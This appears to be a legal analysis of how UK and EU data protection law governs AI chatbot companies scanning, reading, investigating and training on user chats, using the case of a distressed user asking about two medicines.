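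Review is even easier to justify in the UK when an employee reads the chat that evening to decide whether the woman is in danger. The vital interests condition applies if the reading is necessary to protect her, and the ICO states that data protection law doesn't prevent reuse in an emergency. In the EU the company would have to rely on its stated purpose or the compatibility test, but the possible benefit to her would count heavily in its favour. She might object that she told a machine because she didn't want a person to know. If the company also has no plan for contacting her or the emergency services, the employee's reading can't protect her, and an automatic message with a helpline number would do as much without the intrusion. The company therefore needs to decide what its staff can do before it asks them to read such chats.

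The investigation into the wrong drug advice has the best support in case law. She asked the service for an answer and got a bad one, and finding out why is closely connected to providing the service, as in Digi. But the data is far more sensitive than a list of subscribers, so investigators should first try to reproduce the mistake by entering the same two drugs with invented personal details. If they can't, they can justify using her exact wording, but not her brother's name, and they should delete their copy when they have finished.

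Counting similar errors across all the logs is also likely to be compatible, either as research or as statistics, but research looks safer. Under the UK definition of statistics, the results must be aggregate data that doesn't identify anyone, and the company must not use the underlying personal data "in support of measures or decisions" about a particular person. The company has already used the woman's chat to decide whether to help her, so the definition, read literally, would exclude her chat from the count. The restriction on research concerns only the purpose of the particular processing, not everything else the company does with the same data.

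Critics of the count could fairly ask why the researchers need everyone's chats if a random sample would give a precise enough answer. The case for a full search is stronger when the error is rare, because a small sample might contain no examples. If a researcher comes across someone in danger, the company would have to treat any attempt to help that person as a separate use.

Training is the most doubtful of the five uses, and whether it is compatible depends on what the engineers are training. A new detector for dangerous drug advice could qualify as research in the UK if building it involved a real technical problem, and the ICO's example of the face-matching company supports that view. Training a general chatbot on the woman's message to improve its answers looks more like ordinary product development. A company that clearly stated this purpose beforehand might not need the compatibility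 test. But if she had opted out of training, she would reasonably expect the company not to use her chat this way, so the use is probably incompatible.

A developer might reply that training has almost no effect on her, because the model learns from many thousands of chats and nobody uses hers to decide anything about her. It might add that a detector trained only on polite, invented examples could miss people who express despair the way she did. This is a serious argument for training a detector, especially with her identity removed, and it might satisfy the compatibility test even if the work didn't count as research. It is a much weaker argument for using people's messages against their wishes to improve a general product.

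### Why "safety" is too broad

Suppose the company gave "safety" as its only purpose for both investigating the drug error and training a model. A reader of its policy couldn't tell how much data either project needed or when the company would delete it. The investigation needs one chat, perhaps with a few similar ones, and ends when someone finds the cause. Training may need thousands of chats and has no natural end, because a model can always be safer. Most people who received wrong advice about their medicines would probably want the company to find out why, but some of them have asked it not to train on their chats.

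The company could object that these are two stages of the same job, since it investigates an error in order to fix it, and fixing a model often means retraining it. The Working Party does allow a company to group related operations together. But the engineers may not need the woman's chat to fix the error. They could write new questions about the same two drugs, or ask a pharmacist to write them.

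If they do need real chats, the company can name training as a separate purpose and specify that it will train a detector of dangerous drug advice on reported conversations, with names removed, until a stated date. The woman could then object to the training without objecting to the investigation.

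## Which lawful basis can safety review rest on?

Legitimate interests is the most likely lawful basis for most safety review in both the UK and the EU. A company relying on it has to justify scanning everyone's chats and, separately, letting an employee read one of them, because having a person read a chat is a different kind of intrusion. The other bases mostly cover special situations, such as an emergency or a court order. None of them makes a use lawful if it fails the purpose test.

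### Why consent and contract fit badly

Consent must be free, specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. Someone planning an attack would refuse consent, so a detector that depended on it would miss the people reviewers most need to find. The woman in Leeds also can't consent on behalf of her brother. Consent works better for things people can decline without endangering anyone, such as donating chats to a study.

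A company can't rely on contract as its lawful basis just by writing monitoring into its terms. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the EU's Court of Justice considered in 2023 how Meta combined people's Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites. It held that a company can rely on contract only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to something it has promised the user. Safety review seems to fail that test, because a chatbot can answer a question about two medicines without anyone checking the question for signs of danger.

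Contract is a plausible basis for a filter that stops the model from giving the woman a dangerous answer, because the company might argue that safety checks are part of the safe chatbot it promised. It is a much less plausible basis for a search for other people's crimes, and it doesn't cover the brother, who has no contract with the company. Contract would fit well if the woman complained about the wrong answer and asked the company to fix it, since staff would have to read the chat to deal with her complaint.

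Like the Digi ruling, the Meta judgment doesn't bind UK courts.

### Legitimate interests, step by step

A company relying on legitimate interests must show that it has such an interest, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that the interests and rights of the people affected don't outweigh it. The ICO applies the same three steps in the UK. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, state that a company should work through all three and document the result before it starts processing the data. The board also warns companies against defaulting to this basis because it seems less restrictive than the others.

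#### The interest

A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and safety work usually meets those conditions. *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, lists developing a system that detects fraudulent content or behaviour among the acceptable interests. The guidance is about developing AI systems, so it applies to monitoring them only by analogy.

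A precisely stated interest also counts for more when the company weighs it against users' rights. The CNIL gives "providing new services to its users" as an example of an interest that is too broad. By the same reasoning, "finding users who seem to be in immediate danger" should count for more than "safety".

Meta argued that it processed data partly to share information with law enforcement and prevent crime. The court held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim this as a legitimate interest, because it is unrelated to the company's commercial activity. A chatbot company in the EU therefore needs an interest of its own to justify safety review, such as stopping its product from helping people hurt others. Reporting one alarming chat is easier to defend because, under the GDPR's introductory text, a company may have a legitimate interest in telling the authorities about a possible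 crime in an individual case.

#### Necessity

The EDPB asks whether the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that restrict people's rights less. Scanning a random tenth of all chats would be less intrusive, but it would miss about nine out of ten people in danger, so it wouldn't be as effective and the company doesn't have to choose it.

A company still has to justify each part of the scan. Checking messages as they arrive may be necessary, but keeping them all for a month may not be. Software can check a message without storing anything for that purpose, as the Commission's GPT@EC service does. A company that wants to keep messages therefore needs a further reason, such as detecting attacks spread over hundreds of requests.

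When an employee reads a chat, necessity depends mostly on how much of it they see. A reviewer deciding whether the woman is in danger could start with the flagged sentence and a few lines around it, without her name. The reviewer can stop if those lines turn out to come from a short story, and otherwise has a good reason to open the rest. Showing reviewers the whole conversation and the account details every time would be hard to call necessary, even if it is slightly quicker for them.

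#### The balance

Several things count in favour of scanning. It can protect users as well as the company, and the CNIL gives more weight to an interest that the wider community shares. Its example is a private company whose commercial interest in developing a system to fight online property fraud coincides with the public's interest. A scan would also have no consequences for most users. The EDPB (2026) reports that respondents to a public consultation welcomed its view that legitimate interests may support online services' voluntary searches for illegal content. That view concerns the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and may not cover a one-to-one chatbot, but the activity is similar.

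The number of people affected and the nature of what they write count against scanning in the legitimate interest balancing test. In its 2024 draft guidelines, the EDPB warned that some security tools analyse the content of communications intrusively and on a large scale, and that this significantly affects the balance, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest*. People who know that software is looking for signs of despair may also stop mentioning theirs, and then scanning can't help them. This seems a serious drawback, although nobody can measure it from the logs, because they don't show what people chose not to write.

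The balance also depends on what people reasonably expect. The CNIL treats a privacy notice as only one indication of this, so a company can't establish that users expect monitoring just by mentioning it in its notice. Most users of a large online service probably expect some automatic checking for abuse, but fewer would expect an employee, or a contractor at another company, to read what they wrote about their marriage.

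In a CNIL example similar to the Leeds chat, an online coaching platform wants to train a chatbot on conversations between clients and their coaches. The clients expect confidentiality and can't reasonably expect this use, so the CNIL would require their consent. The woman in the Leeds chat was already talking to an AI, which the CNIL also considers relevant, and she might be less surprised that an AI company learns from chats. But what she wrote was at least as private as most coaching sessions.

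Human reading intrudes more on each person but affects far fewer people, and whether it is justified depends heavily on why staff open a chat. The case for reading is strong if a detector has found an apparent plan to kill someone, and weaker if it has found a swear word. The case is also fairly weak if staff open chats at random to test the detector, because they have no reason to suspect those users. Random checks may still be justified, since a company can't otherwise find out what its detector misses, but they should be few and reviewers shouldn't see names.

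### When a user objects

When processing is based on legitimate interests, people can object to it for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop, unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for a legal claim. The burden of proof is on the company (EU Law Analysis, 2024), and it is heavier than in the original balancing test. *New rigorous but practical EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for consultation*, Hogan Lovells' summary of the 2024 draft, explains that the company must prove its grounds are essential.

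Suppose the woman objects because she has a history of depression and finds it upsetting that strangers might read her messages. The company could refuse to exempt her from the scan because people planning to abuse children or attack a school would ask for exemptions too, and the scan would soon be useless. That is a compelling ground for refusal when the scan looks for the gravest dangers, but the company would struggle to use it to defend a scan for minor breaches of its rules.

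Her objection to people reading her chats deserves a different answer. The company could agree that nobody will open them unless the scanner finds one of a few serious dangers, and it would be hard to justify offering her less. It could reasonably keep suicide risk on that list, because her history makes a missed warning more dangerous.

For training, the company should nearly always give way, because it would have to prove that it needs this one person's messages when it has millions of others. It might occasionally be able to prove this for a rare and ingenious attack on the model, but it is unlikely to for her sentence about not wanting to live. This is a difficulty for Anthropic's policy of training on flagged chats even when users have opted out of training.

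The right to object is hard to use in time, because an objection takes days and a scan takes only seconds. The CNIL therefore recommends letting people object in advance, through a checkbox that is easy to find and without any loss of service. Someone who objects later can ask the company to restrict its use of the data while it considers the objection.

### What regulators have decided about chatbots

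The best-known cases concern training or running a chatbot as a whole, so they offer only indirect guidance on safety review. In 2024 the Italian regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate lawful basis. OpenAI challenged the decision in court. Chiara (2025) discusses the case together with an EDPB opinion on AI models, and treats the right lawful basis for training as a main issue. In 2025 the same regulator fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had not properly identified its lawful basis.

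The Irish regulator took X to court in 2024 over the training of its Grok chatbot. According to Kelly and O'Shea, X had turned on data sharing by default for users in Europe, later added an opt-out, and argued that legitimate interests covered the training. X then agreed to stop using the disputed data, so the court never ruled on that argument.

An EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT examined the collection of training data separately from users' prompts and the model's answers, as William Fry's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report* explains. A company with a lawful basis for one stage can't assume it covers the next. The Italian cases also suggest that a company should choose its basis before it starts reviewing chats. If it looks for a justification only after a regulator contacts it, it may lose the case even if a good one existed.

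### When someone's life is at risk

If the woman's message looks like a real emergency, an employee could rely on vital interests to read the chat and call for help. The same basis could cover a chat in which a user threatens to kill someone else, although the GDPR's introductory text treats using it to protect another person as a fallback for when no other basis clearly fits.

Vital interests can't cover the scan that found the message. Meta had also tried to rely on this basis, but the court held that a commercial social network cannot use it to justify processing "in a purely abstract and preventive manner". A chatbot company is in much the same position, because when it scans ten million chats it doesn't yet know that anyone's life is in danger. It therefore needs to rely on legitimate interests for the scan, but may be able to rely on vital interests once it finds that someone is in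 danger.

If the detector flags a sad message that is not an emergency, such as a user's complaint that Mondays make life not worth living, the company should preferably read no further. If it does read further, it should rely on legitimate interests as its lawful basis.

### The UK's recognised legitimate interests

Since 5 February 2026, UK companies have also been able to rely on a recognised legitimate interest. The law firm CMS explains that this basis needs no balancing test, but the company must tell people that it is relying on a recognised legitimate interest and which one. The ICO's *Recognised legitimate interest* (2026) sets out five conditions: crime, safeguarding, emergencies, national and public security, and sharing data with a body that needs it for its public tasks. Wiggin, another law firm, reports the ICO's reminder that this is "a lawful basis and not an exemption", and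 the ICO requires the use to be targeted and proportionate.

The crime condition could cover much of safety review. It applies to processing that is necessary to detect, investigate or prevent crime, or to catch and prosecute offenders. ICO's *Crime condition* gives the example of an insurer that checks new claims for signs of fraud and passes suspicious ones to its investigators. A chatbot company that scans for attempted fraud and sends flagged chats to reviewers is doing something very similar. But an insurance claim is a business document that the customer expects the insurer to check. Most chats are not business documents, and their users don't expect the company to check them, so the company would need a closer link between what it scans for and actual crimes.

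In another of the ICO's examples, a shop owner gives footage of a shoplifter to the police after obscuring the other customers. A company that reports a chat to the police should likewise remove information about people who have nothing to do with the suspected crime.

Oddly, none of the three conditions that sound most relevant fits the woman in Leeds very well:

- **Crime.** Suicide hasn't been a crime in England since 1961, and asking about medicines isn't one either.
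- **Safeguarding.** ICO's *What is the recognised legitimate interest basis?* describes this as protecting people who need extra support to look after their own well-being, or protecting them from harm or neglect. For an adult, it has the same requirement of care needs as the Annex 2 version, so one message may not be enough.
- **Emergencies.** The law borrows its definition from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which is about events that threaten serious damage to human welfare across the UK or a region of it. One person's crisis is probably too small.

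The company would therefore do better to rely on vital interests or ordinary legitimate interests in her case. If she were 15, the safeguarding condition would be much more useful, because it doesn't require a child to have care needs.

Recognised legitimate interests also don't cover most of the work that follows a model's mistake. Giving wrong advice about two drugs isn't usually a crime, and investigating it or counting similar errors doesn't clearly meet any of the five conditions. People keep their right to object under this basis, according to Syrenis' *ICO's recognised legitimate interests guidance*. A company also can't use this basis to let software alone make a significant decision about someone. According to CMS, ordinary legitimate interests can now support such decisions in the UK if the decisions involve no special category data and the person can contest them and have a human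 intervene.

### Does any law require companies to read chats?

OpenAI and Anthropic both list legal obligation as one of their bases for preventing abuse. That basis applies when, for example, a court orders a company to hand over the chats from a particular account. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that legal obligation is the appropriate basis whenever the law requires an organisation to share data. It is harder to find a law that requires a chatbot company to look for abuse.

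American law, for example, requires online providers to report child sexual abuse images they become aware of, but doesn't require them to search for any. An American duty also doesn't count as a legal obligation under either GDPR, because the EU version recognises only EU and member state law and the UK version only UK law. A company that scans UK users' chats for these images should therefore rely on legitimate interests or the crime condition.

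#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most obvious place to look for a duty to monitor. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk".

| Article | Who must comply | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it records events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 |
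| 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the event logs they control, normally for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce those risks, and track and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | In practice, with the high-risk rules |
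| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and investigate them | In practice, with the high-risk rules |

The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement has been in force since July, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Articles 72 and 73 have little effect until then, because they depend on the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Article 55 already applies, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

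An ordinary consumer chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system. Even if it were, Article 12 would require a record of events that helps people trace what went wrong, not a full record of every conversation. Time stamps, version numbers and error codes might be enough for some systems. Data protection law also overrides the six-month minimum in Article 19 where it requires something different.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act binds companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic if their models reach the systemic-risk threshold, as their strongest ones presumably do. They must then track serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to someone's health. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models lists several, including user feedback, reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. A company could argue that it can't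 track incidents without looking at chats, but a duty it can meet in so many ways is too vague to require any particular employee to read any particular chat.

The duty is much clearer after a specific accident. Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk chatbot to decide how urgently patients need care, and its bad advice puts one of them in intensive care. Once the rules apply, Article 73 will require the provider to investigate, which it could hardly do without reading what the patient typed and what the system answered. Legal obligation would be a sound basis for reading that conversation, but it would not justify reading other patients' conversations unless the investigators had reason to think the same fault had affected them.

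For general monitoring, the AI Act is more useful as support for a claim of legitimate interests. The CNIL allows a company making such a claim to take into account that its processing helps it comply with other legislation, and gives the example of a large platform improving its content moderation under the Digital Services Act. A model developer could make the same argument about Article 55. The processing would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and users could still object.

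#### The UK

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, which doesn't create a legal obligation under UK law. The Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties about illegal content, but Parliament designed it mainly for search engines and services where users encounter each other's posts, so a private conversation with a chatbot often fell outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would make all chatbot providers comply with the illegal content duties.

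Such duties strengthen the case for scanning for illegal material, but they do little to justify reading the Leeds chat, which contains nothing illegal. A company therefore has even less reason in the UK than in the EU to claim that the law requires it to read the messages of a user in her position.

### The article the EU may add to the GDPR

The EU may soon give AI companies a clearer basis for using personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal included a new Article 88c, under which companies could rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

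An early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, still contained the article, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* criticised it for creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. The member states then dropped the article in a text dated 15 April 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* (2026) reported this as final and noted that the states had gone further than the EDPB and the EDPS, which had supported the idea in February if it came with safeguards. The article was still missing in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

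In September a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, restored the article as Article 88bis. The Council adopted it as part of its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then agree on a text before the article can become law and companies can rely on it.

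*AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, calls the article a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and argues that companies' commercial interests would generally override users' rights. It points out that the article would also cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and chats from decades ago. The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' duty to provide safeguards, but noyb replies that these apply to any processing anyway.

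That last point is right, but noyb goes too far in calling the processing automatically lawful. As Cornelißen explains, the article refers to the existing legitimate interests basis, which includes the balancing test. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE) makes the complaint about the September draft more carefully. It expects the article to create a presumption that AI development is valuable to society, which would tilt the balance against students and teachers even if the test formally survives. It also objects that the draft removed protections that were in the Commission's version, including an exclusion for children.

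Supporters include CERRE, a Brussels think tank, whose *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the Commission's version would remove significant legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe. The Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the Council's position as a simplification that maintains "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

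The article would probably change safety review less than either side expects. It would arguably cover scanning chats as part of operating an AI system, but companies already rely on legitimate interests to do this. The main gain would be for training, where that basis is more contested. A separate proposed exception deals with sensitive data.

### Does a chat with a machine count as a private communication?

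Laws on the secrecy of communications could require more than a lawful basis, but they probably don't apply to an ordinary chat. The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects messages that people exchange through services such as WhatsApp, and a chatbot isn't a person. The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 defines communication more widely, to include signals between a person and a thing. But interception under that Act means making a message available to someone other than its sender or intended recipient, and the chatbot company can argue that it is the recipient. Both arguments are weaker when several people share a chat, or when an agent reads and sends emails for its user.

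### The likeliest basis for each use of the Leeds chat

The table applies only to uses that have passed the purpose test. Because the chat reveals the woman's health, each use also needs an Article 9 condition, which is often harder to find.

| Use | UK | EU | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scans the chat for signs of harm | Legitimate interests; the crime condition for crimes | Legitimate interests | It scans for a short list of serious dangers and keeps no more than it needs |
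| An employee reads it to decide whether to act | Vital interests if her life seems in danger, otherwise legitimate interests | The same | There is a specific reason to open the chat, and the employee can do something to help |
| Investigators examine the wrong drug advice | Legitimate interests, or contract if she complained | The same; legal obligation after a serious incident with a high-risk system, once those rules apply | They can't reproduce the error without her exact words |
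| Researchers count similar errors in all logs | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests | A sample would be too small, and the researchers don't see names |
| Engineers train a detector | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests | Invented examples don't work well enough, and people can object |
| Engineers train a general chatbot | Legitimate interests, doubtful for such a private chat; consent is safer | The same | She could reasonably expect this use and hadn't opted out |

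## What if a conversation reveals health or other sensitive facts?

A company can't rely on legitimate interests alone once a chat contains special category data. Article 9 of the EU and UK GDPRs prohibits the use of such data unless one of ten conditions applies, and neither legitimate interests nor the UK's recognised legitimate interests is among them. A company could pass the necessity and balancing tests and still have no right to scan the chat from Leeds for signs of suicide.

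Lawmakers wrote most of the ten conditions with employers, hospitals, courts and researchers in mind. A chatbot company still has to find one that fits, because its users often talk about their health.

### How many people tell chatbots about their health

Wong (2026), in *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI*, reports that 34.1% of Americans aged 18 to 24 have gone to a chatbot for mental health support. People in serious distress seem more likely to do this. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had asked it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help, compared with almost half of users with severe psychological distress.

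People also commonly ask AI about drugs and physical illness. In a US survey of 995 people, 32.3% of those aged 18 to 29 had asked AI about drugs or other substances, and nearly half of the people who asked did so at least monthly (EconoTimes, *Survey Finds 32.3% of U.S. Respondents Ages 18 to 29 Used AI*, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) found people using chatbots to diagnose themselves and make sense of lab results. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that about as many adults turn to AI for health information as to social media.

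Most of these surveys record whether people have ever done something, so they can't show how much of a company's log is sensitive. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate from its own logs that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have chats containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time, that is more than a million people a week. To produce the estimate, OpenAI had to use software to look for those signs, so it was deliberately using health data.

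### How broadly the Court of Justice reads the category

Three rulings of the Court of Justice make it hard to argue that a chat log is ordinary data.

The earliest, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), dates from 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded environmental body to declare private interests, and an ethics commission would publish parts of the declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from that name, and the court held that this was enough to make it special category data, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself. By the same logic, a man who asks a chatbot to suggest a birthday present for his husband has disclosed special category data.

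The 2024 ruling in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23) concerned customers who ordered medicines from a German pharmacy through Amazon. The medicines needed no prescription, and some customers may have been buying for somebody else. The court held that the orders were still health data because a probable link between the medicine and a person's health was sufficient. The woman in Leeds disclosed more than those customers, since she listed her medicines and wrote that she took them. A company also couldn't avoid treating such questions as health data by pointing out that some of the people who ask them are carers or pharmacists.

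In the Meta judgment (C-252/21), the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. It makes no difference whether the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. If a user mentioned antidepressants once in a long chat about plumbing, the prohibition would therefore cover the whole chat.

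Read literally, the rule on mixed data could cover a company's entire store of logs, because at least one user is bound to have mentioned an illness. Applying the rule to each chat separately seems more sensible, but the company would then have to scan every chat to find the sensitive ones, and scanning is itself a use of the data.

UK courts don't have to follow any of these rulings, and the ICO takes a somewhat narrower approach to inferences. It treats an educated guess about someone as special category data only if the organisation makes the guess in order to treat that person differently. This helps a company that merely stores the chat about the husband's present, but not one that uses a detector to guess whether a user is suicidal, because it does so in order to treat that user differently.

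### The condition the NHS has

If the woman had told her GP the same things, the practice could have relied on Article 9(2)(h), which permits the use of health data without explicit consent for diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. A health professional or someone else with a legal duty of secrecy must be responsible for the data.

A chatbot company could hire nurses to read flagged chats, but that probably wouldn't make the reading health care if nobody treated the user afterwards. A company that set up a real clinical service behind its chatbot could use this condition, though it would take on the professional duties that come with it. A company running a general chatbot must use another condition in the list.

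### The conditions a chatbot company might use

#### Explicit consent

Explicit consent requires an express statement, so the woman doesn't give it just by typing something sensitive. It suits chats donated for a study or for training a detector. It could also cover the employee's reading that evening, if the chatbot asked her whether she would like a person to look at her message and she agreed.

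It can't cover the scan, or anything she writes about her brother's health, for the same reasons that ordinary consent can't.

The model also uses her health data when it answers her about the two drugs, and explicit consent is probably the best available condition for that use too. The difficulty with Article 9 therefore arises before any safety review.

#### Vital interests

Articles 6 and 9 both allow a company to use personal data to protect someone's vital interests, but Article 9 requires that the person whose data it uses be physically or legally incapable of giving consent. If the woman writes that she has taken all her tablets and then stops replying, an employee can rely on Article 9 to read the chat and call an ambulance. While she is still writing clear sentences, she is very likely capable of consenting, even if she is in despair.

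This result is awkward because most people would accept reading the chat of someone in danger more readily than any other use. A regulator is unlikely to punish a company for sending that person help, but a company that reviews thousands of such chats a week can't base its procedure on the hope that the rule won't be enforced. It would do better to ask users first whenever there is time.

The condition doesn't cover threats to others either. A user who describes a plan to shoot classmates may mention a psychiatric diagnosis, but that user can normally give or refuse consent.

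#### Legal claims

A company may use special category data when this is necessary to bring or defend a legal claim. If the woman took the two drugs together on the model's advice, fell ill and threatened to sue, investigators could examine her chat under this condition. They could probably do so even before she hired a lawyer, if a claim was a realistic prospect.

But any chat could in theory lead to a lawsuit, and if that were enough to meet the condition, the prohibition would mean nothing. The condition therefore doesn't justify scanning all chats or keeping them in case someone sues. It also doesn't cover investigating a wrong answer that harmed nobody, even though doing so might prevent a later injury.

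#### Substantial public interest

Article 9(2)(g) allows uses that are necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, but only on the basis of a law. In the UK that law is Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018, which lists 23 conditions for such uses. A company must meet one and, with a few exceptions, also have a written policy explaining how it complies and how long it keeps the data. Four of the conditions cover purposes close to safety review.

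| UK condition | What it requires | How far it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing or detecting unlawful acts | Asking for consent would defeat the purpose | Fits a scan for planned attacks or child abuse, including any health remarks in those chats; doesn't fit a scan for suicide risk |
| Protecting the public, for example against failures in services | A "protective function", which asking for consent would hinder | Sounds right for the wrong drug advice, but investigators could ask the woman without spoiling their inquiry |
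| Confidential counselling, advice or support | The service is confidential, and the provider can't get consent or would harm the service by asking | Lets a helpline note what a caller tells it about her brother; a chatbot company whose staff may read chats would struggle to call its service confidential |
| Safeguarding | The person is under 18, or is an adult whose care needs leave them unable to protect themselves; consent is unavailable or asking would undermine the protection | Could support a scan of teenagers' accounts; doubtful for the woman |

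A UK company thus has a plausible condition under Schedule 1 for reviewing conversations to find criminals or protect children, but not to find an adult who may be about to attempt suicide. Parliament probably didn't intend this. It wrote the schedule in 2018, when few people confided in software, and assumed that anyone worried about an adult's safety would be a social worker, a charity or an employer who knew the person.

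The EU has no common list. A company there needs an EU or national law that permits the particular use and protects the people affected, and national laws differ. The AI Act's duty to track serious incidents is probably also too vague to serve as that law.

#### Public health and device safety

Article 9(2)(i) covers public health, including the safety of medicines and medical devices. It seems to fit a count of dangerous drug advice across all logs, because an error that affects thousands of patients is a public health problem.

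The condition has a requirement similar to the one for health care. In the UK, either a health professional or someone who owes a duty of confidentiality must be responsible for the work. A developer could put a doctor or pharmacist in charge of the study. It could also argue that its own researchers owe users such a duty, but it would then have to accept limits on what else they may do with the chats.

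In the EU, the company also needs a law that provides for the work. The maker of a medical device has one, because device law requires it to monitor the product after sale. A general chatbot usually isn't a device, since its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosis or treatment. A company that avoids the medical label to escape the device rules also loses the clearest legal reason to study medical harm. Even for a device, the condition wouldn't cover searching for users who are planning violence or training a model to chat better.

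#### Research

The research condition is the most useful one for counting errors. In the UK, the work must be necessary for research or statistics, have the required safeguards, and be in the public interest. The public interest requirement is easy to overlook because the UK's general definition of scientific research includes commercial projects that mainly benefit the company. A developer should have little trouble showing a public benefit if it publishes how often models give dangerous drug advice and why, but will find this harder if it keeps the results to itself.

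A new detector that counts as research might also meet this condition, but the UK's research rules don't cover ordinary product development or the employee's reading of the conversation. In the EU, a researcher also needs an EU or national law that allows the use, so the same study may be lawful in one member state but not in another.

### Is the sensitive data only incidental?

Developers could reply that this analysis misunderstands general chatbots, which accept whatever people type. The company doesn't ask for medical details, can't predict which messages will contain them, and handles a question about antidepressants just like one about plumbing. An email provider is in the same position. They could add that if one sensitive sentence made the whole service unlawful without a special condition, hardly any service that lets people write freely could operate in Europe, which lawmakers can't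 have intended.

The best support for this argument is *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 ruling on search engines. Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages about them, including one that reported a conviction for sexually assaulting children. Google can't check every page for sensitive facts before listing it. The court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the search engine must examine a link once the person concerned asks it to. The ruling predates the end of the Brexit transition, so it generally still counts in UK courts, although higher courts may depart from it.

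In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied similar reasoning to AI. In urgent proceedings, it refused to stop Meta from training models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court considered that Article 9's prohibition takes effect for sensitive facts about third parties in those posts only when the third party asks for the facts to be removed. If other courts agree, the brother in Leeds would have to find out that the company holds his data before Article 9 could protect him.

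The comparison with search engines fails in two ways. A search engine points to pages that other people have already published, whereas a chatbot company receives private messages directly from the people who write them and creates the log itself. The court also considered the public's freedom of information, but nobody else has a right to find the woman's message.

A later ruling also points the other way. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided in December 2025, an anonymous user placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court of Justice held that the marketplace's operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. Publishing such an advertisement does far more damage than storing a private chat, so the ruling doesn't settle the matter for chatbots. But it makes it risky for a company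 to assume that it has no duties until someone complains.

The argument is most convincing for ordinary storage and for answering questions that only happen to mention an illness. It fails for a detector that looks for self-harm, because the company designed that detector to find health data. It is somewhat more convincing for a detector that looks for fraud and happens to scan a remark about diabetes, but the company should still prevent the detector from recording the remark.

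### The exception the EU may add

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which isn't yet law, would add an AI exception to Article 9 as point (k). It addresses the sensitive facts that companies unintentionally collect when they train models on huge collections of text. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), the Commission's version would require a company to try not to collect such data, to erase any it finds, and to at least protect the data if erasing it would take disproportionate effort.

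The position the member states agreed in October narrows this exception considerably. It allows sensitive data to be present only incidentally and as a residue, as Cornelißen explains. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. According to ztfr.eu, the Council also wants companies to check regularly that their safeguards work and to document the results. A company relying on the exception would still need a lawful basis under Article 6.

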